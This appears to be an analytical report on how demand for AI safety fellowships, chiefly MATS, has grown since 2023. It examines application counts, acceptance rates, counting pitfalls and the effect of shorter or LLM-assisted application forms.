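# Student and early-career demand for AI safety research after 2023

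## What AI safety research is, how students enter it, and what counts as demand

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend; interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model as it turns an input into an output; evaluation, which measures what a model can do and is inclined to do; and technical governance, which develops the tools and standards that companies and regulators need to make AI rules effective. Since 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, publicly warned of serious risks from advanced AI, more students and early-career researchers have tried to enter the field. The size of the increase depends a good deal on what counts as demand.

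*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's philosophical roots to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about what would happen if machines became more intelligent than humans and saw human oversight of such machines as urgent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, followed in 2016 with a technical agenda of five problems: how to keep systems from doing damage on the way to their goal (negative side effects), keep them from collecting reward without doing the task (reward hacking), supervise work that people cannot easily check (scalable oversight), let systems learn by trial and error without disastrous mistakes (safe exploration), and keep them reliable in conditions unlike those of training (robustness to distributional shift).

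Safety researchers study these problems with much the same methods as mainstream machine learning researchers, such as training neural networks and writing benchmarks. "Mainstream" here means research on AI methods and applications whose main aim is not safety. Safety research differs in its aim, and *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines the field on that basis. It counts a project as AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

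That test is clear, but aims are hard to observe from outside. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among the methods for preventing harm, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and easier to sell. Two doctoral students could run the same experiment with it, and only one might call it safety research. Counts based on researchers' own descriptions will therefore include some relabelling, meaning work that people would have done anyway under another name.

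There is also disagreement about which topics count as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that their definition includes research on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation, although many people in the field treat these topics as marginal and reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. The fellowships tend to use the narrower definition. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, for example, calls for research projects "to reduce catastrophic risks from AI". A count of fellowship applicants will therefore miss many students who would be safety researchers under the wider definition, such as those who study biased hiring software. This has little effect on comparisons across years, provided the programmes keep using the same definition.

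### Ways in

A common first step is an introductory course of a few days or weeks. MATS (2026) is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs fellows with AI safety mentors. It looks for applicants who know the field about as well as someone who has finished a course from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Student-run AI safety groups at universities teach similar material and help members find research projects and jobs.

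Fellowships come next. These are fixed-term research placements with a mentor, usually lasting two to six months. Part-time fellowships fit around a degree or a job. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* offers three months of remote work at 5 to 20 hours a week. Full-time fellowships usually pay. For the summer of 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, plus housing and $12,000 of computing. Pivotal runs a nine-week programme in London for about 25 people at a time. AI companies have started their own fellowships. More than 200 people have gone through Anthropic's since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot in April.

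The slow route is a doctorate, in which students can write a safety thesis in an ordinary computer science department. Some get outside funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, promises its highest-ranked scholars up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years, on top of the normal fellowship (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). Some people skip all of this and go straight into a job at an AI company, a government institute or a non-profit, based on engineering or research they did elsewhere.

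### Interest, applications, applicants, places and people at work

Demand means the number of people who want to do AI safety research and act on it, for instance by applying to a programme. Nobody measures that number directly. People who write about the field's growth instead use stated interest, applications, distinct applicants, programme places, or the number of people already working in the field. They often switch between these measures as though they rose and fell together, although one can change without the others.

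Stated interest is what a person says they want to work on, in a survey or on a form. Expressing it takes little effort. The expression-of-interest form from Constellation, which runs the Astra Fellowship, takes about a minute to fill in. Stated interest can therefore grow without any growth in applications. Suppose that 200 students at a university tell a survey one year that they would like to work on AI safety, that 500 do so the next year, and that 30 apply to a programme in both years. Applications can also rise when students' interests have not changed. If jobs in mainstream machine learning become scarce, for example, students may start applying to safety fellowships because the fellowships pay.

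Within one round of one programme, the number of applications is close to the number of applicants. MATS (2026) found only seven people with two entries each in its summer 2026 round, and removing the duplicates left 2,203 applicants. The two numbers differ more when rounds or programmes are added together, because some people apply to more than one. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, of the 2,200 people in that pool who said whether they had applied to MATS before, 567 had, or about 26%. The other 1,633 were new to MATS but not necessarily to the field, since some will have applied to SPAR or Pivotal first.

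Repeat applications have also become easier. In 2026 MATS moved to three fellowships a year, with deadlines in January, June and September. It encourages people it has turned down to try again, and now lets anyone who applied earlier in 2026 sign in and pre-fill the form. One person could therefore be counted three times in the year's total.

The same thing happens across programmes, where it is harder to see. Suppose 1,000 people want a fellowship, and each applies to two of the four programmes available. The programmes receive 2,000 applications, or 500 each if they are spread evenly. If the same 1,000 people apply to all four programmes two years later, there are 4,000 applications. Each programme can then truthfully report that its applicant pool has doubled, even though the number of people who want to do AI safety research has not grown.

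In this example, an applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is still one in ten (100 places for 1,000 people, assuming that nobody takes two places). But each programme's acceptance rate has halved from 5% (25 of 500) to 2.5% (25 of 1,000), which makes competition seem twice as fierce. The programmes would have to compare lists of names to detect that the odds are unchanged, because a single programme cannot tell a newcomer to the field from someone who is now applying to more programmes.

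The number of places in AI safety programmes depends on money and mentors, so it can grow without a rise in applications, and more applications do not by themselves add places. Some places also go to people who have already done another fellowship. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an undated analysis on the forum LessWrong, looked at 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and found that 139 of them, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. The profiles came from LinkedIn and cover roughly a third to a half of all alumni, by the author's estimate. People are less likely to list less selective programmes there, so the true share may well be higher. Adding up the places in all nine programmes would therefore overstate the number of new researchers, because some people would be counted more than once.

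Unlike all of these, the number of people working in the field is a stock, which builds up over time. MATS says approximately 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. A programme with 100 places a year and the same retention would add about 80 people to the field each year even if its places and applicant pool never grew. Employers can also enlarge the field by hiring experienced engineers who never applied to any fellowship, and that growth would not be evidence of student demand. The number of distinct applicants, preferably first-time ones, is the best of the five quantities for measuring demand, but it is also the hardest to obtain.

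### The acceptance rate

Programmes and applicants often quote the acceptance rate as a measure of how sought-after a fellowship is. The formula is simple:

acceptance rate = people accepted / applicants

A programme's acceptance rate can fall because more people apply, because it has fewer places, or because it counts applicants differently. A programme that accepts 120 of 2,000 applicants has a rate of 6%. The rate falls to 3% if applicants double to 4,000, or if the programme loses half its funding and can take only 60. It also falls to 3% if the programme starts to count everyone who opened the form, when only half of them finished it, even though the numbers of completed applications and acceptances haven't changed.

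The share of applicants who receive offers varies greatly depending on the stage at which applicants are counted. In summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* put the number of offers at 126. MATS first used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It then scored the rest on research and technical skills, and the higher scorers applied to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

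| Applicants counted | Number | Offers as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 2,203 | 5.7% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 6.3% |
| Reached the mentor stage | 804 | 15.7% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's stream | 189 | 66.7% |

Accurate acceptance rates can still mislead if they count applicants at different stages. Comparing an early round's rate among mentor-stage applicants with a later round's rate among all applicants could suggest a sharp fall in the odds of admission even if there was none. MATS tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, and Pivotal reports a rate of around 3%. Without knowing which stage each rate covers, it would be rash to conclude that Pivotal is harder to get into.

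"Accepted" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to offers or to people who start. Someone with two offers can take only one, so across the field offers outnumber the people who start. These overlaps increase as each person applies to more programmes.

A steady acceptance rate is not evidence of steady demand. The rate is the number of places divided by the number of applicants, so if both double, it stays the same even though twice as many people apply.

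The acceptance rate can also reduce applications, because a student who reads that a fellowship takes 3% of applicants may decide not to apply. Pivotal evidently worries about this, since its announcement tells readers that the figure "shouldn't do most of the work" in their decision. Application counts leave out people who want to do the research but are deterred in this way, so they can understate demand as well as exaggerate it.

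### What an application costs

An application is better evidence of demand than a survey answer because it takes effort. The amount of effort has varied widely between programmes and from year to year. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, some mentors in the summer 2024 round asked applicants who had passed the first stage to spend up to ten hours on selection problems. For winter 2026, MATS considered only applicants who had submitted a general form and at least one separate application to a mentor's stream.

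One applicant who kept a public log of their applications around that winter round recorded 22 hours on MATS: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS made no offer. With six other programmes, the total came to a little over 60 hours. Astra took more than 15, while a fellowship called ERA took three and a half and ended in an offer. This applicant was an unusually strong candidate who already had a first-author paper, and the typical applicant may spend far less time. The log does show how applications take less time after the first. Astra accepted the coding score and references already supplied for MATS, and the applicant could reuse answers from one general form in the next with light changes. Such reuse leads to the double counting in the invented example, and in this case one person accounts for seven applications.

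For summer 2026, MATS shortened its application to one that most people could finish in one to two hours and moved the tests to later stages. Pivotal did much the same for its third-quarter cohort, with a main form that should take most people under an hour and another 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. It also offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a candidate it later accepted. Both programs had good reasons to want more applicants, but a one-hour application is weaker evidence of commitment than a twenty-hour one, so a count that includes applications from before and after the change mixes stronger and weaker evidence.

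Language models make applying even easier. In its summer 2026 round, MATS ran applicants' free-text answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 applicants whose text it could analyse, or 37%. The share flagged was 7% for the first writing sample and about half for the questions on technical governance. The detector makes mistakes, and MATS warns that it may wrongly flag people who write in a second language and use a chatbot to tidy their prose.

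The flagged applicants may have been somewhat less serious. On the free-text question that most people answered, mentors ranked 9.7% of the applicants whose answer looked entirely human and 5.1% of those whose answer Pangram flagged. Mentors were still willing to consider about 22 people with a flagged answer for a place. Across the whole pool, the detector's score was only weakly related to success. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a lower AI score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MATS could not tell whether reviewers marked down machine-written prose or whether weaker candidates were more likely to submit it.

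Chatbot use alone doesn't show that easier applications inflate the counts, because a person can use a chatbot to write an application they would have made anyway. The timing still gives some reason to suspect inflation. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 1,296 in the winter 2026 round to 2,210 in the summer round, just as the form became shorter. If none of the 772 flagged applicants would have applied without a chatbot, which is implausible, they would account for more than four-fifths of the rise. The real share is surely smaller, since people were using chatbots before 2026 too, but estimating it would require the same check on an earlier pool.

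The shorter form most likely brought in people with a real but weaker interest, who would not have spent a weekend applying. Repeat applicants cannot explain the increase, because the 1,633 first-time applicants alone outnumbered the entire pool of the previous round. And 90% of applicants passed the first screening, which suggests that few were clearly unsuitable, although the bar at that stage was low and about 60% of those who passed went no further than the next stage. The extra applicants should be included in a count of demand, but not in a growth rate that starts from a year when applying was much harder.

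MATS has since made the form longer again. For the winter 2027 round, which closed in September 2026, applicants needed a few hours for two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. MATS also warned in its *Frequently asked questions* that it might disqualify anyone who used a language model to write any part of the application. If the summer pool grew because applying took little effort, the number of completed applications should have dropped in the winter round.

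## How many people apply to MATS

MATS has the most complete public record of applications of any AI safety fellowship. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for five consecutive rounds.

| Cohort | Round | Completed applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
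| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| 9.0 | Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | +48% |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

These counts come from an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026, which is on a general web-hosting service rather than MATS's own site. MATS almost certainly produced it, because it uses five cohorts of application records, mentor evaluations and an alumni survey that an outsider could hardly have obtained, and its recommendations are for the autumn 2026 selection. Parts of the text appear to have been written by a coding agent (a note on one data error ends "Saved to project memory"). The counts are simple tallies, and there is little reason to doubt them. Duplicates barely affect them, since between three and 24 people per round have more than one entry. The commentary is less reliable, because some of it contradicts the tables beside it.

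### Summer against summer

Both winter rounds drew fewer applications than the summer rounds before them, by 26% and 11%, probably because students can give up a summer more easily than a term. Applications rose 66% between winter 2024–25 and summer 2025, then fell 11% in the next round, but both figures are poor measures of demand because they mix growth with seasonal differences.

MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* makes the mistake of comparing a winter with a summer when it describes the pool as having "roughly doubled" from 878 to 2,210. That increase is a factor of 2.5. Between the summers of 2024 and 2026, the pool grew by a factor of 1.9. The rise from 1,296 to 2,210 when MATS shortened its form was also from a winter to a summer, so some of it would probably have happened with the old form.

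The winter comparison has its own flaw. In spring 2024, a single form took applications for both the coming summer and the following winter. A comment on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a 2024 report by Rocket Drew, Ryan Kidd and Laura Vaughan, mentions 1,331 applicants for the two programmes together, about 150 more than the completed applications for summer alone. MATS ran a separate round for winter that autumn, with most deadlines on 6 October. If the 878 excludes people who applied for winter in the spring, the true baseline could be as high as 1,025, and growth to the next winter would be about 26% instead of 48%.

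Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, gives higher rates. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) put the growth in applications at 70% a year. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, "depending upon how you slice it".

The completed applications that MATS had by then support the bottom of that range at best. They grew by a factor of 1.23 from summer to summer and 1.48 from winter to winter. The two rounds of each year total 2,062 for 2024 and 2,750 for 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.33. Applicant numbers give a rate near 1.7 only if one starts in summer 2023, when MATS had 461 applicants. From then to summer 2025, the pool grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Kidd may also have used counts from an earlier stage of the application, a possibility that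 matters a good deal for the latest jump.

### What MATS counted in summer 2026

The 52% rise between the last two summers is only real if "completed" meant the same thing in both years. It almost certainly didn't.

Until 2025, each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own applicants. Applicants for summer 2025 filled in an intake form and then applied separately to the streams they wanted. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the programme added some central review for winter 2025–26 and fully centralised it for summer 2026.

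On the first form of the new process, applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. After the first screening, MATS used language models to grade the remaining applicants' materials against rubrics. For the empirical track, which is by far the largest, it combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

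technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS also multiplied the research skills grade by 1.0 if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. A physicist with an excellent publication record could thus lose 40% of this grade, the largest component of the score. The top scorers went on to the mentor stage. MATS says about 600 people reached this stage, although its own funnel lists 804. The smaller number probably refers to the empirical track alone, which accounted for 638 of the 804.

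The 2,210 completed applications were counted before any screening. Removing duplicates leaves 2,203 applicants, the figure in the top row of MATS's funnel. The count includes everyone who finished the form, which took an hour or two, even if they never applied to a mentor.

The 1,454 for summer 2025 looks like a count from the other end of the process. Kidd puts that round's acceptance rate at 4.3% of first-stage applicants and about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS had 98 fellows that summer, so the two rates imply two different pools:

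98 / 0.043 ≈ 2,280 first-stage applicants

98 / 0.07 = 1,400 applicants who finished

The published figure of 1,454 is close to the second result and far from the first. The next round's requirement of at least one stream application also supports the second result. On a like-for-like basis, then, about 2,280 people applied in summer 2025 and 2,203 in summer 2026, a fall of 3%.

That estimate is rough. Some people turn down offers, so MATS probably accepted more than 98. It made 126 offers for 120 places in 2026, and the same ratio a year earlier would mean 103 offers and almost 2,400 first-stage applicants. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd put the rate for the "last program" at around 5%, maybe 4%, of those who filled in the intake form. If that was summer 2025, the first-stage pool was between 1,960 and 2,450, and the change to 2026 was between a 12% rise and a 10% fall.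 A larger rise is possible if Kidd's 4.3% counts people who started the intake form and abandoned it, because the 2026 count excludes them, but a 52% rise would require a lot of abandoned forms.

The start of the series is similarly puzzling, because in spring 2024 Kidd reported 1,220 applicants for that summer on a MATS fundraising page, only 36 more than the number of completed applications. The gap may be small because that year's process had no separate stream application to come back for, so few people had the chance to drop out halfway. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account, describes a form on which people chose their mentors and answered those mentors' questions as they went. One part of it listed 18 mentors, ten of whom had set questions. The applicant wrote answers for 13 mentors in all, got interviews with three, and accepted an offer from a mentor whose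 questions they hadn't had time to answer.

The summer rounds can therefore be put in two series:

| Summer round | Completed applications | First-stage applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,184 | 1,220 |
| 2025 | 1,454 | about 2,280 (implied) |
| 2026 | 2,210 | 2,203 |

Growth in completed applications sped up from 23% to 52%, while the number of first-stage applicants grew by about 87% in the first year and then stopped growing. The first-stage series is better for measuring the most recent change because it compares people who had done roughly the same thing. Unlike the series for completed applications, it also fits Kidd's September 2025 remark about 70% growth.

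The growth over two years is much more certain than the growth in either year. Both series grew by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 over the two years, or about 35% a year. This rate is slightly below Kidd's range, and some of the growth may be due to the easier application form.

Flat numbers in 2026 would be surprising, because several changes should have increased applications. MATS had shortened the general application and begun to advertise in earnest, sponsoring several podcasts and NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. If the first-stage pool stayed the same size despite these changes, fewer people may have been willing to complete the older, longer application. One possible reason is that MATS added rounds in 2026, so a student who missed the January deadline could apply in June instead of waiting until the following winter. Others may have applied to competing fellowships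 instead. MATS forecast that the autumn 2026 pool would be at least as large as the summer one, but it treated the 2,210 figure as comparable with earlier ones, and so as evidence of substantial growth.

### Applicants before 2024

The published series starts about a year after Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings, so it doesn't include applications from before the warnings. Earlier figures come from MATS's reports on individual cohorts. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* gives 461 applicants, and the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives 429.

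Neither is a clean baseline. MATS took applications for summer 2023 from 8 April to 7 May. Bengio had signed an open letter in March calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and news of Hinton's departure from Google and his warnings about AI broke on 1 May, six days before the deadline. Most of the 461 applicants had probably heard some of this debate by the time they applied, though few can have decided to apply because of Hinton.

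The only figure for summer 2022, the first round with open applications, is Kidd's acceptance rate of 33%. MATS says its early cohort had 30 fellows. If that was the summer 2022 cohort, roughly 90 people applied, and the pool grew about fivefold in the year before Hinton spoke out. This is a guess from two round numbers, but the pool must have been small, and its growth to 461 was well under way before the warnings could have had much effect.

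The next big increase came in spring 2024. The summer pool grew by 157% in a year, from 461 to 1,184, and the winter pool grew by 105%, from 429 to 878. No later year-on-year rise in completed applications, summer or winter, was nearly as large. The winter 2023–24 pool, which formed in the months after the warnings, was 7% smaller than the summer pool before it. Winter pools are usually smaller by more than that, so there may have been some underlying growth, but there was no rush of applicants in the second half of 2023.

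The spring 2024 jump was not due to an easier application, since applicants in 2024 faced much the same kind of demanding question as those in 2023. In the 2023 rounds, the mentor David "davidad" Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden switches and chance. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, asked for about ten hours of research on a small open problem. The programme accepted that such demands would discourage some good candidates.

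Pay does not explain it either. Stipends fell from $40 an hour in summer 2023 to $30 the next winter, because a survey of alumni found that many would have come for less. The summer 2026 stipend is $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week, so pay has hardly changed since the cut, even before adjusting for inflation.

A better explanation is that MATS had more to offer. It had 15 mentors in summer 2023, while a commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* counted 39 on the list for summer 2024. Four of those 39 worked on AI governance, which MATS had barely covered before. Students with no interest in the older agendas now had a reason to apply. By summer 2026, 520 of the 2,203 applicants (24%) did not choose the empirical track at all, and some of them would have found little to apply for three years earlier.

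Advertising may have contributed as well. In May 2023 MATS said it usually reached people through word of mouth, AI safety Slack groups, job boards and two forums where people discuss AI risk. For that summer it had added a Twitter post and a mention on Rob Miles's AI safety channels on YouTube and TikTok, but it had not yet seen "a massive influx" from them.

### Places and acceptance rates

The number of fellows has grown more slowly than the number of applicants. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, its largest cohort to date and twice the size of the cohort three years earlier. Over the same period, the number of applicants grew 4.8-fold and the number of mentors more than sixfold.

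| Round | Fellows | Mentors | Acceptance rate | Who counts as an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | – | 33% | Stage not given |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 15% | 461 applicants |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 15% | 429 applicants |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 planned | – | about 9% | 878 completed applications |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 4.3% | First-stage applicants |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | about 7% | Completed applications |
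| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 5.7% | First-stage applicants |

The rates also differ slightly in what counts as acceptance. In summer 2023 MATS accepted 69 people for an online training phase, but some mentors then cut their groups, and only 60 people (13% of applicants) went on to do research. The winter 2023–24 rate is for the research phase. The retrospective on that winter gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another. The 9% for winter 2024–25 is the planned number of places divided by completed applications.

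Kidd forecast an acceptance rate of 3–5% for summer 2024 and compared it to MIT's. The forecast appeared in an appeal for donations while the round was still open. At that rate, MATS would have accepted at most 61 fellows.

The MATS acceptance rate rose from 4.3% in summer 2025 to 5.7% in summer 2026, counting first-stage applicants in both years. The 7% figure for summer 2025 uses a different applicant count, so comparing it with 5.7% wrongly suggests that MATS became harder to get into. Using the 120 fellows instead of the 126 offers lowers the 2026 rate to 5.4%, which is still a rise. MATS had added 22 places while the applicant pool stayed about the same size. The long fall in the acceptance rate from 33% seems to have ended by 2025.

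Acceptance rates varied widely between mentors. In summer 2023, one mentor accepted nobody because no applicant met the required standard, while another accepted 31%. The following winter, rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. MATS found that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants in summer 2026 but only 6.2% of first-time applicants, mainly because a larger share of returning applicants got through the early stages. A first-time applicant's chances were therefore lower than the overall rate suggests.

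By late 2024, money and MATS's selection of mentors limited the size of its cohorts more than the supply of willing mentors did. In 2023, MATS had named mentors' time as its limiting constraint, although it was also short of money and had to ration places among the mentors it chose. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, nearly three times the 80 that MATS expected to take. For the following summer, it had 115 prospective mentors and used 57. Kidd says the programme took every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2025–26.

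MATS has most recently grown by moving from two cohorts a year to three. Three cohorts of 120 would make 360 places, compared with 123 across summer 2023 and the following winter. The autumn cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026 and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations. MATS has not published how many people applied to it, so the summer applicant pool is the latest that can be compared with earlier years.

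### Who applies, and for what

Applicants in summer 2026 could choose several tracks, and on average they chose about 1.6 each. Three-quarters of them chose the empirical track.

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Offers as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

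The rows overlap, so a person who chose both theory and empirical work and received one offer appears in both. The table therefore cannot show which track is easiest to enter. Compute infrastructure passed a smaller share of people than the empirical track at every stage, which contradicts MATS's commentary that the theory and compute infrastructure tracks passed more people than the empirical track at most stages.

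The education figures have worse problems. MATS gives these shares of completed applications by level of education:

| Round | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| Summer 2025 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

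The totals for the first four cohorts come to about 100%, allowing for rounding and a few blank answers. The row for summer 2026 adds up to only 75%, so about 550 people are missing from it. The doctoral share drops from 28% to 8% in the same row, while the bachelor's and master's shares hardly change. The most natural explanation is that the 2026 form recorded doctorates differently and the analysis left out many of the answers as a result. If every missing applicant was at doctoral level, the doctoral share would be 33%, in line with the earlier rise. The true share could be anywhere between 8% and 33%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

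In the table, the bachelor's share of applicants falls from 44% to 35%, while the doctoral share rises in every cohort until the faulty row, where it drops sharply. The written conclusions get this trend backwards, saying that applicants are becoming less formally credentialed, with a growing share at bachelor's level and a modest decline at doctoral level. The front page of the cross-cohort analysis repeats the mistake.

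The rows for summer 2024 and summer 2025 look sound and show rather different sources of growth. Multiplying the shares by the number of completed applications gives about 520 applicants at bachelor's level in both summers. Applicants at master's level increased from about 380 to 480, and those at doctoral level from about 240 to 390. Nearly all the growth therefore came from people who had or were working toward a graduate degree. But these figures count only completed applications, and undergraduates may have been more likely to drop out before applying to a stream.

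Current university enrolment would be a better guide to student demand than applicants' highest level of education. MATS describes the enrolled share of applicants as stable, but it has no enrolment data for summer 2024, and its summer 2026 figure comes from a newly explicit question. That leaves only the three rounds in between to support the claim, and two of those were winter rounds.

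## Other fellowships and courses, and the growth in places

For most programmes other than MATS, only one or two numbers are public, often rounded and sometimes second-hand. Programmes tend to publish how many people took part but not how many applied, so growth in places is easier to track than growth in demand.

Most places are in programmes other than MATS. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's publications on hiring and training, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. MATS's three cohorts would make up about a sixth of them. The estimate covers about 20 programmes, including part-time ones such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and is partly extrapolated from data that end in late 2024.

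In the table, "published" means the programme itself released the number, and "relayed" means it comes from someone else. Old fundraising appeals may contain some of the missing numbers.

| Programme | Applications or acceptance rate | Participants or places |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Growing 4.7-fold a year, September 2025 (relayed) | Over 7,000 trained in total (published) |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About 2% accepted, January 2026 (relayed) | Over 200 since early 2025 (published) |
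| Pivotal | About 3.5% accepted, undated (published estimate) | 15 in 2024, 38 in 2025 (published) |
| SPAR | No public figure known | Over 130 projects, spring 2026 (published) |
| ARENA | No public figure known | About 30 per cohort (relayed) |
| LASR Labs | No public figure known | 12 to 16 per cohort (relayed) |
| ERA | No public figure known | Names of winter and summer 2026 fellows (published) |
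| AI Safety Camp, GovAI, Astra, OpenAI | No public figure known | No public figure known |

The numbers in the last column measure different things, so they shouldn't be added up. BlueDot Impact has trained its 7,000 people over several years, and some of them took courses in biosecurity. SPAR counts projects, which can take more than one person. The figures for ARENA, an engineering bootcamp, and LASR Labs, where small teams work on a research paper, are cohort sizes, so calculating an annual total would also require the number of cohorts. ERA names its fellows in *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, so readers can count the fellows but not the applicants it turned down.

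Only Pivotal has figures for both places and applicants. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, an undated post apparently by Pivotal's staff, describes the 3.5% as an estimate. A reply to the post says that Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The reply's "rough guess" is that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes have stayed about the same for two years, because capacity has grown as fast as interest.

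If Pivotal's own acceptance rate was 3.5% in both years, it had about 430 applicants in 2024 (15 / 0.035) and 1,090 in 2025 (38 / 0.035). The implied 150% rise is not evidence of growing demand, because assuming a constant acceptance rate makes applicants grow exactly as fast as places. That assumption also fits MATS poorly, since the program became much harder to get into between 2023 and 2025.

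Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that a few receive thousands of applications per cohort. Both claims are plausible, but Żurek had not published the data behind the 3% figure when the review came out.

### Two second-hand figures

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave two of the table's figures in the January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said that applications to BlueDot were growing by "something like 370% per year" and that the Anthropic Fellows Program had accepted "like 2%" of its applicants.

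The BlueDot figure goes back at least to 9 September 2025, when Kidd wrote in a forum comment that Josh Landes, apparently of BlueDot, had shared a growth rate of 4.7 times a year. A 4.7-fold rise is an increase of 370%, so the interview almost certainly repeated the same figure rather than newer data. The comment omits which courses the rate covers, how long a period it describes and how many applications BlueDot started with. The same rate could describe a rise from 500 applications to 2,350 or from 5,000 to 23,500.

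Growth at this rate cannot last long, whatever the starting point. A course with 1,000 applications would have more than 100,000 after three years. Kidd made the same point in the interview and thought BlueDot's advertising and marketing had probably caused the growth.

Other programmes also send people to BlueDot. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that almost half recommended BlueDot by name and nearly all encouraged the applicant to try again next time. One rejected applicant can therefore add an application to both BlueDot's total and the fellowship's next round. The letters came from the author's own circle, and nobody knows how many recipients took the advice. But with hundreds or thousands of rejections per round, even a small share would have a noticeable effect on application numbers.

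The 2% figure for Anthropic can't be traced beyond Kidd, who introduced it with "I think" and gave Anthropic's "big name" as the reason. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025 but doesn't report how many people applied. According to a copy of Anthropic's job description, Constellation manages the applications and interviews, so it presumably has that number.

If 2% of applicants were accepted across all cohorts, 200 fellows would imply about 10,000 applications. The total would be about 13,300 at an acceptance rate of 1.5% and 8,000 at 2.5%. Kidd's remark described the programme before January 2026, so this range assumes that it also holds for later cohorts. It is also unclear whether the 2% counts everyone who started an application or only those who finished one. The fellowship probably gets thousands of applications, but these estimates are too uncertain to use for calculating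 a growth rate.

### How new places create applications

Anthropic's programme did not exist before 2025. Anthropic announced it in 2024 and planned to match the first fellows with projects in March 2025. Every application to it therefore counts as growth in a total for the whole field, including applications from people who would otherwise have applied only to MATS or Astra.

Some of the other applicants will have wanted to do safety research for years but had no suitable opening until a new programme appeared. They belong in a count of demand because they want to do the research, but their interest began before the programme opened. A jump in applications after a programme opens is therefore weak evidence that something happened that year to make students care more about AI safety.

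Much of the money for new places comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who works on its capacity-building team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Only part of that money paid for training places, because the team's grantees include conferences, student groups and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as well as MATS, BlueDot and Constellation. Coefficient Giving's separate technical AI safety team made its own grants of more than $150 million that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

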